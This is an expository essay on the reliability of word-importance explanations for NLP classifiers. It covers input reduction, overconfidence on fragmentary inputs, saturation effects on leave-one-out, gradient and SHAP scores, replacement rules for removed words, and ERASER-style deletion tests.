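In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model predicts the start and end of its answer separately, so each answer has two probabilities, and the model selects the span with the highest product of the two. It answered "Stanford University" to every version of the question below.

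| Question | Start | End | Product | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the |
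| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

"Broncos" had the lowest score, although without it nobody can tell which team the question is about. The model's confidence stayed at about 0.8 through five deletions and fell to 0.20 only when "Where" was deleted. The longer fragments above are therefore examples of over-confidence, but the last one is not.

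In the most extreme published example, a model answered a question about a paragraph in which John Jacob Astor IV gives the inventor Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

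Some of the other fragments are easier to defend, such as "Where", which was left from "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" and still indicates that the answer is a place. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing". The model still predicted a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. That prediction is clearly wrong for the reduced hypothesis, because the premise says the two people are dancing.

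Across the full validation sets, the reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence was slightly lower on the reduced inputs than on the originals for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA.

### What people made of the fragments

To find out whether the fragments still supported the answers, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw an original with two shortened versions and chose the shortened version they preferred. Input reduction had produced one version, and the other had the same number of words deleted at random.

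| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The models would score 100% on the reduced examples because the sample included only examples they had answered correctly, and the search rejected every deletion that changed a model's answer. The table therefore measures how much meaning the deletions destroyed, not how well people perform compared with models. On SQuAD and entailment, the deletions destroyed most of the meaning.

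Human accuracy hardly fell on neutral pairs. "Neutral" is the natural answer when a fragment has too little information to confirm or contradict the premise, so a worker who chose it whenever in doubt would do well on these pairs without understanding them. But such habits can't explain all the SNLI results. If the workers' answers had been unrelated to the correct label, they would have chosen each label at the same rate whichever label was correct, and the three accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 141%, compared with 208% for the intact hypotheses.

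Some evidence must therefore have survived in the remaining words, as the published examples suggest. In one, the premise describes a man adjusting dials with his mouth open, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" was reduced to "sleeping", from which a person can reasonably guess "contradiction". Feng and colleagues write that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, but that claim is too strong for SNLI.

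People's preferences were close to even on most rows, so the search was not keeping the words that people consider central. The exception is VQA, where people moderately preferred the input-reduction version, while on entailment pairs they leaned towards the random one. A useful further control would be to run the model on the random versions. If it kept its prediction on most of those as well, its predictions would depend so little on the question that deleting words at random would be enough to show it.

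### Could the search have found these by accident?

A nine-word question has 510 shorter versions, not counting the empty one, and the model must give an answer to each. Searching so many odd inputs may reveal strange behaviour in almost any model. If a model labelled single words at random, at least one word of an eight-word hypothesis would get the original SNLI label 96% of the time. Input reduction is a stricter test because the label must survive every deletion, but beam search tries several orders of deletion. On SQuAD, random guessing would almost never produce the same span, but the paragraph is still intact, and the model may tend to choose the same span from it whatever the question is.

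Feng and colleagues ran fifty reduced SNLI inputs for each label through the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different design from the model used in the search. It gave the same prediction for 122 of the 150 inputs (81.3%), whereas unrelated guesses would match about a third of the time. Most of these fragments are therefore not quirks of one network. The most likely common cause is the training data. The hypothesis-only classifiers showed that the wording of SNLI hypotheses contains clues to the label, and two models could easily learn the same clues.

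Feng and colleagues knew about those clues but attributed the behaviour mainly to poor uncertainty estimates. Both explanations can be true, since a real clue can be too weak to justify the confidence it produces.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) noted that the 2018 study had not checked whether its fragments reflect real patterns in the dataset. They tested this directly, but with photographs instead of text. Using a similar backward search, they kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on whole images classified 92.5% of these remnants correctly, the same as for the full images. Four people, choosing from ten classes, got 19.2% right. New networks trained only on the remnants also reached 92.5%, while networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached only about 50%.

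Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain valid statistical signals and are not an artefact of poor calibration. But the original network selected the pixels that supported its own prediction, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the label. The remnants also transferred badly between networks trained on whole images. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The 81.3% agreement on SNLI may therefore be due in large part to that dataset and to its having only three labels.

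Another possible cause is the late phase of training, which raises confidence after the predictions are already right. If so, a model saved early in training should resist input reduction. Feng and colleagues ran the method on copies of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data, and the earlier copies gave similar results. Late overfitting therefore cannot be the whole cause, at least for this model, and stopping training sooner would not fix the problem. Feng and colleagues concluded that models need a training objective that accounts for uncertainty, and then fine-tuned their models on the reduced inputs.

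### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

The low score for "Broncos" was accurate, although it looks like a bad explanation because the question depends on that word. Deleting the word moved the two probabilities from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88, so the model did not need it. Feng and colleagues accept this, and write that the failure is one "of the model itself". Someone who saw the low score for "Broncos" on the heatmap could have discovered the fault without deleting any more words. Feng and colleagues add that leave-one-out would miss a similar fault that appears only after several words are deleted.

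That second case is weaker evidence against leave-one-out. For the nine-word question, each score measures only the effect of removing one word from the full question. The scores can't be used to predict how the model will respond to "did practice Super?", so its response to that fragment can't prove them wrong.

Readers usually also take a heatmap to be a list of separate contributions, as if each word added its own amount to the result. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, and input reduction does test it. Suppose the margin between two labels is a sum, $m = b + \sum_i c_i$, with one fixed contribution $c_i$ per word. Deleting a word then removes only its own contribution, so the ranking of the remaining words never changes. The words disappear in order from the smallest $c_i$ to the largest, and the last one left is the top word of the original heatmap. Carter, Mueller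 and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, prove a similar result for a backward search on any model that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum.

Feng and colleagues found that the surviving words were not the ones the heatmaps had marked as important. So the words do not contribute separately in these models, and reading a heatmap as if they did is misleading even if every score is correct.

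Jacovi and Goldberg list the 2018 study among several that refute an explanation method by counter-example. They call this trend unproductive because any explanation simpler than the model has to fail on some inputs. Their objection is fair when the evidence is a few hand-picked failures, but it is weaker against input reduction, which shortened the inputs of three whole validation sets to about two words on average.

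In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object to treating the surviving words as the reasons for the model's prediction. A word the model can do without may still have contributed to the original prediction, and they call overlooking this hindsight bias. They give the example of a small network that reads a row of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. The network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting both digits. But a search for the smallest input with the same answer always ends with a single digit, such as one 8, which doesn't show that the network counted anything.

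Their alternative trains a small additional network to predict, from the model's internal states, which words the model can already discard. On the digit task, this network discards nothing at the first layer and keeps all the 8s and 1s after the model has combined the digits with the query. For a BERT model's answer to the Broncos question, an exact search again left an odd fragment, while their method kept the named entities and the word "practice" in both sentences of the paragraph. The method does not fully avoid the problem, because the additional network's training depends on whether the model's output stays the same on masked inputs.

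The digit example also shows that a short remainder does not prove a fault. A row consisting of one 8 does contain more 8s than 1s, so the network is right to give the same answer. The word "did" supports no answer at all. Hindsight bias is a good reason not to use "did" to explain the original answer, but a confidence of 0.91 is still wrong, however the model handled the full question.

One-word questions may be an unfair test of a model that never saw any in training, and Hase and colleagues agree that its outputs on them depend partly on accidents such as the random seed. But they point out that, for a given trained model, the change in input must have caused any change in confidence, because nothing else changed. Training on fragments would produce a different model. The behaviour also occurs without deletions. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and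 colleagues searched for changes to a question's meaning that should have changed the answer, and found cases where the model kept its answer with an even higher probability.

Both the model and the usual reading of heatmaps are therefore at fault, but the evidence against the model is stronger. Leave-one-out correctly showed that "Broncos" did not matter, and the human study shows that on SQuAD the models stayed confident after most of the meaning was gone.

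### Searching for a sufficient set of words

Carter and colleagues explain predictions with a similar search whose rules avoid some of these problems. They define a sufficient input subset as a smallest set of words $S$ that keeps the model's output at or above a chosen threshold, $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, when an average embedding replaces every other word. A fragment like "did practice Super?", with a confidence of 0.20, would fail any reasonable threshold. Their search masks every word in turn, then restores words in reverse order until the output reaches $\tau$. It doesn't stop masking when the output first falls below $\tau$, because confidence can recover as more words are removed.

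If the output is above the threshold even with every word masked, the method returns nothing. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default that no particular word explains. The answer in the Tesla example could be such a default. If the model would have given "Colorado Springs experiments" with high confidence for a blank question, then "did" had nothing to do with the answer, and input reduction kept it only because it had to leave at least one word.

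On beer reviews, this method produced subsets of words that make sense. For a convolutional network that had predicted a good aroma, typical subsets were "grapefruit, mango, pineapple" and "smell, amazing, wonderful". The stricter rules may have helped, but so may the task, since single words can be real evidence of a good aroma. Subsets from this network were mostly insufficient for a recurrent network trained on the same reviews, and vice versa. This is consistent with the 81.3% agreement on SNLI, because exceeding a high threshold is harder than choosing the same one of three labels.

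The original method can also give readable results on sentiment. Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019), in *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, applied input reduction to BERT classifiers that judge the sentiment towards one item in a review, without ever deleting the words that name the item. For "The staff should be a bit more friendly", a standard BERT model kept "friendly" and wrongly predicted "positive", while a model adapted to restaurant reviews kept "should" and correctly predicted "negative". Most of the fragments they discuss make sense, but these come from only eleven reviews. They suggest that a less obvious fragment, "had", survived because the word is common in factual statements about laptops. That may be true, but a reader can easily find a reason for almost any surviving word.

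*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even when the replacement for missing inputs is fixed, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even approximating its size well is intractable in general. The paper also warns that step-by-step searches for very small sets may make matters worse by giving the model increasingly unfamiliar inputs.

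They also distinguish this fixed-replacement test from stricter ones, in which the prediction must stay the same when other values replace the missing ones. "Did" passes the fixed-replacement test because the answer doesn't change when the rest of the question is removed. It would surely fail a stricter test, because many different questions about the same paragraph contain "did".

Software packages now treat input reduction mainly as an attack on a model. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), which describes a toolkit and shares its first author with the 2018 study's team, classifies it as an adversarial attack because the results are usually nonsensical. The 2019 paper also uses it to explain predictions, for example to show that "in downtown" is enough for a model to label a name as a location. TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, includes a version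 that ranks words by actually deleting them, does not use beam search and never deletes common function words. This version could not reduce the Tesla question to "did" by the same route, because it would not delete "what" or "on", so its results are not comparable with the lengths published in 2018.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, three members of the original team (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) kept leave-one-out but replaced the model's confidence with conformity, a measure of how well the prediction agrees with the labels of similar training examples. They reasoned that leave-one-out and gradient scores both depend on confidence, so neither can be more reliable than the confidence itself.

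## How overconfidence distorts word scores

A word score is the difference between the classifier's output for the real text and its output for an altered text. The score can mislead because the output is so flat around the real text that removing a word hardly changes it. It can also mislead because a word's effect depends on which other words are present, or because the altered text is so unlike the training data that the output for it means little.

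### Saturated confidence

Suppose a classifier has two labels and its logit for "negative" is always 0. Its logit for "positive" is 0 for a review without opinion words, and "wonderful" and "funny" each add 4. The confidence in "positive" is then 0.5 with neither word, 0.982 with one and 0.9997 with both. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of only 0.018, the drop in confidence when that word is removed from a review containing both, although together the words raise the confidence by 0.50.

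Gradient methods give even smaller scores, because the confidence $p$ changes with the logit $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

This slope is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.0003 at 0.9997. If a word's contribution to the logit shrinks in proportion to its embedding, gradient times input multiplies the slope by that contribution, which is 4, and gives each word a score of about 0.0013. That is about a thirteenth of the leave-one-out score, which gradient times input is supposed to approximate.

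Small scores are mainly a problem when readers compare words from different texts. Within one text, if there are two labels and the logit is a sum of word contributions, a word that adds more to the logit always gets a higher leave-one-out score, so the ranking is still correct. Between texts, the same word can get very different scores. "Wonderful" scores 0.018 next to "funny" and 0.482 in a review where it is the only opinion word. A word that adds just 0.1 to the logit would score 0.025 in a review with no other evidence, which is more than "wonderful" gets in the confident review with "funny", even though "wonderful" adds forty times as much to the logit.

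Saturation also hides evidence against the prediction. Suppose the review also contains a third word of praise, worth 4, and the word "slow", worth −4, so the logit is still 8. Removing a word of praise lowers the confidence by 0.018, but removing "slow" raises it by only 0.0003. A heatmap that colours words by the size of their scores would leave "slow" almost white, even though it changes the logit as much as each word of praise does.

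The obvious repair is to score the logit instead of the probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend this for DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparison with a chosen reference input. In their example, scoring a sigmoid output (the two-label form of softmax) gives a single input of 50 a score of 0.5, but gives two inputs of 100 only 0.25 each. In the film review, leave-one-out on the logit gives "wonderful" and "funny" 4 each, which add up to the full 8. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also define a word's score as a difference in logits. Using log-probabilities would not solve the problem, because the logarithm of $p$ is almost the same as $p - 1$ when $p$ is near 1, so each word would still score about 0.018.

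The logit of a single label can mislead in its own way. A word that adds 4 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet it scores 4. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the word's average contribution $C_j$ across all $K$ labels from its contribution $C_k$ to label $k$:

$$C'_k = C_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} C_j$$

The word that raises every logit equally then scores 0.

How often saturation matters in practice depends on the task. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, and inferred that saturation was not common there. Saturation is extreme in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that, once the written reasoning is in the context, the average loss on the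 answer is between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to probabilities between 0.996 and 0.9999. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the model only has to copy it. The study scores attention heads instead of words. In the distilled models, which learned from the outputs of other models, a single head out of hundreds held at least 96% of the total importance, so the scores looked decisive even though almost no signal was left. Word heatmaps could mislead readers in the same way.

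### Redundant words

Scoring the logit doesn't help if either word alone is enough for the network. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that behaves like $y = \min(1, i_1 + i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient for both is zero. The table applies the same idea to three invented film-review classifiers, which all have a confidence of 0.9997 when both words are present and 0.5 when neither is.

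| How the classifier uses the two words | Confidence with one word | Leave-one-out on confidence | Leave-one-out on the logit | SHAP on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word adds 4 to the logit | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Either word is enough | 0.9997 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both words are necessary | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.25 |

If either word alone is enough for the prediction, leave-one-out scores both words zero, and a reader sees an empty heatmap beside an almost certain prediction. The zeros correctly describe the effect of removing one word, but they don't mean that neither word played a part. If both words are necessary, leave-one-out gives them too much credit, because their scores add up to 1.0 when confidence rose by only 0.50.

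Better calibration would not solve this problem. A cautious classifier that returned 0.80 whenever either word was present would also give both words a score of zero. This would be reasonable behaviour, since a review with two words of praise is usually still positive without one of them.

SHAP averages a word's contribution over the possible orders in which the words are added. For the first classifier in the table, a word adds 0.482 if it comes first and 0.018 if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. For the other two, the values are 0.50 and 0 in some order, so the average is again 0.25. The two words' scores therefore add up to the full 0.50 in every case, but they don't distinguish a classifier that needs both words from one that needs either. Leave-one-out is better suited to finding how a small edit would change the prediction, and SHAP to finding which words carry the evidence.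 Attribution methods may agree so poorly partly because they answer different questions like these. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Trained networks can also share credit this way. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, which are strings written in a four-letter alphabet, with up to three copies of a short pattern inserted. DeepLIFT divided the importance among the copies in a sequence, so each scored less than a single copy would have. A reader comparing scores across sequences might conclude that the network had responded weakly to the pattern in the sequences where it appeared most often.

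In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated text should get no extra credit. They score each part of a language model's prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. In their example, a person asks the way to a café. Two people say to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want the first speaker to get most of the credit and the second almost none. But their mathematics gives exact duplicates zero each, so neither speaker would get any credit. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, which can't be true if the added text is a copy, because the original's score then drops to zero. The method prevents repetition from inflating importance, but like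 leave-one-out, it misses the importance of text that is duplicated.

That blind spot will probably persist, because researchers still commonly estimate leave-one-out scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates this score for every token in a prompt. The algorithm gives each token a weight between fully present and deleted, which a language model can apply through its attention mask. Estimating the scores with less computation does not change what they measure, so two passages that each contain the answer would still both score close to zero.

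### What SHAP has to assume about a blank text

SHAP can give each word 0.25 only because the invented classifiers return 0.5 when both words are missing. Lundberg and Lee require completeness, which means the scores must sum to the output for the full text minus the output for the blank text. Suppose the first classifier returned 0.95 for the blank text and its other outputs stayed the same. The scores would then sum to only 0.05, and each word would get 0.025. The heatmap would not show the other 0.95, because SHAP would not assign it to any word.

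Overconfidence damages SHAP most when the classifier sees no review. If half of all reviews are positive, it should then return about 0.5, but the experiments on shuffled and shortened texts give little reason to expect that it will. Scoring the logit instead of the confidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the classifier returned 0.95, a logit of 2.94, the logit scores would sum to 5.06 instead of 8, a loss of about a third, compared with nine tenths on the confidence scale.

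Integrated Gradients depends on the blank text in the same way. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that the method has an advantage under saturation because its path crosses regions where the output changes substantially. This works for the first classifier, whose confidence on the blank text is 0.5, and gives each word a score of 0.25. But the confidence reaches 0.982 halfway along the path, so about 96% of each score comes from the half nearer the blank, where every embedding is at less than half its strength. These scores depend almost entirely on how the network responds to inputs that no real text could produce.

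### Heatmaps that shift after a harmless deletion

Feng and colleagues noticed a different problem during input reduction: deleting a word ranked as unimportant can sharply change the ranking of the others. In one SQuAD example, the paragraph describes a contest sponsored by QuickBooks, in which Death Wish Coffee won a free advertisement. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the search deleted "contest", leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important remaining word. The search then deleted "QuickBooks", which was ranked as the least important word, and "advertisement" dropped to last place, even though the model gave the same answer throughout.

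Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that the explanation changes sharply although the output does not. Let $x$ be a text, $i$ the word whose score is of interest and $j$ another word that the search deletes. The score of $i$ changes by

$$\phi_i(x_{-j}) - \phi_i(x) = \bigl[f(x_{-j}) - f(x)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x_{-i}) - f(x_{-ij})\bigr]$$

where $x_{-ij}$ is the text without either word. If deleting $j$ is harmless, the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket compares two texts that both lack word $i$, and the harmless deletion reveals nothing about it. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 for the question with both words, 0.90 without "QuickBooks", 0.40 without "advertisement" and 0.90 without either. (These numbers are invented, as Feng and colleagues show only the colours.) The score of "advertisement" then falls from 0.50 to 0 when "QuickBooks" disappears.

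Redundant words produce the opposite jump. If either "wonderful" or "funny" is enough for a confident prediction, both score zero. Deleting "wonderful" leaves the confidence at 0.9997, but "funny" now scores 0.50. Both heatmaps are correct, and they mislead only readers who treat the scores as separate, fixed contributions.

Overconfidence explains only part of this. When each word adds 4 to the logit, deleting one of them lowers confidence by less than two points but makes the slope $p(1-p)$ about 53 times steeper. With two labels, however, the gradient scores of all the remaining words grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A word can drop from first to last only if words interact inside the network or if a different answer becomes the runner-up. The second explanation is plausible for SQuAD, where the model chooses among all the positions in a paragraph. Calibration would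 not keep the heatmap stable in either case.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the shift with a single question and do not report how often such reversals happen. Earlier researchers had produced similar shifts in image explanations by searching for image changes that would cause them. Here, routine deletion of the least important word was enough. The example is therefore more troubling for ordinary users, who might well shorten a question or correct a sentence without trying to alter the explanation.

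### Scores measured against unfamiliar text

Saturation and interaction would distort word scores even if the outputs for altered texts were sensible. Hase and colleagues question whether those outputs are sensible. In their one-word sentiment classifier, every score depends on the output for a lone mask token, which never occurs in the training data.

Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random starts, both give "good" a 0.98 probability of being positive and "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. They have learned the same things about both words. The first copy gives a lone mask a 0.50 probability of being positive, so both words score 0.48. The second gives the mask 0.97, so "good" scores 0.01 and "awful" scores 0.95. Someone comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the second copy hardly reacts to praise.

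Readers expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its data. When an input is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, the random seed and the designers' choices have more influence on the model's output, and therefore on the score. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanations convey different information from what people expect.

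There is some evidence that word scores in ordinary classifiers are influenced by factors readers don't expect a heatmap to reflect. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether attribution methods systematically favour certain positions in the text or certain tokens, such as commas and full stops. It concludes that these preferences can come from the attribution method, the type of model and the random seed.

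A serious objection to Hase and colleagues' argument is that a trained model's response to a mask is a fact about that model, however strange the input. They accept this, so they think the earlier and more common complaint is too weak. That complaint is that nobody can tell whether a fall in confidence comes from lost information or from unfamiliar input. They reply to the objection that the score may accurately describe the model's behavior without measuring what readers think it measures.

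Whether the reply succeeds depends on the reader. Hase and colleagues use "people" to mean the typical person who has heard that these scores identify the words that matter to a decision, but they do not test what such people believe. Their assumption seems safe for a patient or a judge reading a heatmap. But a developer whose classifier will receive forms with blank fields wants to know how it responds to gaps, so the raw response is the right quantity. The misalignment is also a matter of degree. Hase and colleagues note that random seeds affect predictions on familiar inputs too. BERT also learned to fill in masked words during its original training, so its response to a mask isn't entirely random, although the sentiment data didn't teach the classifier which label a mask should get.

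Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs call an attribution faithful only if it predicts how an intervention will change the output and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Gradients often fail to predict the effect of removing a word, as in the saturated film review, and removal methods usually alter inputs in ways the model wasn't trained on. Guide Labs has an interest in this definition, since its own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked text and meets the training requirement by design. But the reasoning is sound and agrees with that of Hase and colleagues.

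Unfamiliar inputs can also push predictions in a consistent direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour on a scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the image, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on altered inputs, $q_k$, with how often it does so on intact ones, $r_k$:

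$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_{k} q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

The bias is zero if a classifier assigns labels in the same proportions to intact and altered inputs. If it divides intact scans equally between "tumour" and "healthy" but labels 90% of the altered ones "healthy", the bias is 0.37.

A shift like this changes the scores of everything the method removes. When the prediction is "tumour", blacking out any region lowers the confidence, so irrelevant regions look important. When the prediction is "healthy", blacking out a region raises the confidence, so regions that support the prediction can appear to count against it. The second copy of the sentiment classifier, which tends to label a mask positive, has the same fault on a small scale. Sridhar and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on medical exam questions. They argue that the bias is superficial because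 a linear correction to the logits reduces it. If they are right, the network may still detect the remaining evidence and go wrong only in its last step.

### Five ways to remove a word

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, a better choice of what replaces a removed word might help. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules on two datasets, SNLI (inference) and SST-2 (film reviews). They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, choosing the same tokens for every rule. They used accuracy on the altered texts as an indirect measure of how familiar those texts were to the classifier.

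| Replacement rule | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy compared with other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the network can't attend to it | Among the best two |
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Deletion | The text becomes shorter | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros takes the place of its embedding | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
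| Generated text | BERT suggests other tokens, and the method averages over them | Often more than 10 points below the best |

On SNLI, the better of the two leading rules beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the largest leads were 2.4 points for BERT and 4.7 points for RoBERTa. All four differences were statistically significant, so the choice of rule matters even when the classifier and the missing words are the same. Hase and colleagues also tested training on texts with missing words as a remedy, and it eliminated most of these differences.

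These results count against some common defaults. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest zero embeddings as the blank text for Integrated Gradients, and LIME users usually delete words. In their later experiments, Hase and colleagues used mask tokens for Integrated Gradients and attention masks for LIME. Their ranking may not hold for other models and types of data. Sridhar and colleagues found that changing the replacement reduced missingness bias inconsistently, and that some models with built-in support for missing values had more bias when they used it.

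Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. It falls when an input is strange, but it can also fall when a replacement adds new evidence. If BERT fills the gaps in a damaged positive review with ordinary words that happen to be critical, the result may be a familiar kind of negative review. The classifier would then be marked wrong for calling it negative, even though that label fits the new text. Generated text could therefore rank low without being the least familiar of the five. Its low rank does show that the classifier won't necessarily respond to natural-looking text as if a word were simply missing.

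### Filling the gap with generated text

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a deeper difficulty with generated replacements. They studied input marginalization, a method from 2020 that masks one word, asks BERT for likely replacements $w$ and averages the classifier's output over them:

$$\bar f = \sum_{w} P(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

The score of the original word depends on how far the average $\bar f$ lies below $f(x)$. But BERT's suggestions often include the original word. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT assigns "stepping" a probability of 0.979 when that word is masked. The average is then almost entirely the classifier's output for the intact review.

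If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, and the classifier's average output for the other suggestions is $g$, the fall in confidence is

$$f(x) - \bar f = (1 - q)\bigl(f(x) - g\bigr)$$

For "stepping", this is at most 0.021, even for a classifier that relies on no other word. The published method converts both outputs to log-odds before subtracting, which changes the scale but still gives predictable words low scores. In an example about hot air balloons, "hot", "air" and "balloons" all scored close to zero, and their scores stayed close to zero when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights. Predictable words are common. BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of the tokens in film reviews, 59% in inference examples and 65% in longer reading-comprehension texts.

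A better language model would not remove the problem, because the method measures what a word adds when it can already be guessed from the others. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this conditional way of defining a missing input from one that fills the gap without regard to the other words, and note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. The words in a sentence almost never are independent. Conditional scores can even credit a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier responds only to "hot". If "hot" is hidden but "air balloons" is visible, the language model restores "hot" and the output rises. SHAP with generated replacements would then give some credit to "air" and "balloons", because they led the language model to restore "hot".

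Input marginalization uses more natural inputs than deleting single words does, but it did not beat deletion on any of the four measures that Pham and colleagues considered fair to both methods. One reason is that deleting a single word does little damage. The table shows how many points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on texts altered in three ways.

| Alteration | Film reviews | Inference | Reading comprehension |
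|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Some of the loss in the last row is unavoidable, because nobody could classify every review correctly from half its words. But generated replacements improved LIME's results on tests that retrain the classifier, which is consistent with its heavily damaged texts being part of the problem. They did not make LIME's scores agree any better with the words that human annotators had marked as important.

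SHAP depends on damaged texts to a similar degree. Its formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of other words in the text. In a twenty-word review, half of the weight in each word's score therefore goes to the effect of adding the word to a text with at most nine other words, and a twentieth goes to the effect of adding it to an empty text. Leave-one-out avoids nearly all of this damage, but it gives low or zero scores to words that can replace each other. SHAP and LIME can detect the importance of those words only by running the classifier on texts with many words missing, where its confidence is least trustworthy.

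## Tests that delete the words marked important

Researchers commonly test a heatmap by deleting the words it marks as important and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. The test is easy to run, and unlike asking people whether a heatmap looks right, it measures the model's behavior. But like the word scores, it relies on the classifier's confidence in text with words missing.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

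DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two most widely used measures their standard form. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let $R$ be the set of words that an explanation marks, $x_{-R}$ the text without those words and $x_R$ the text with only those words. Then

$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{-R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

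Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier's confidence drops sharply when the marked words are deleted. Sufficiency is low if confidence stays about the same when only the marked words are kept. Either score can be negative, which means the classifier became more confident after losing part of the text.

Attribution methods rank words instead of selecting a set, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. With $R_k$ for the words above cut-off $k$ and $L$ for the list of cut-offs, the average is

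$$\overline{\mathrm{comp}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k \in L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-R_k})\bigr]$$

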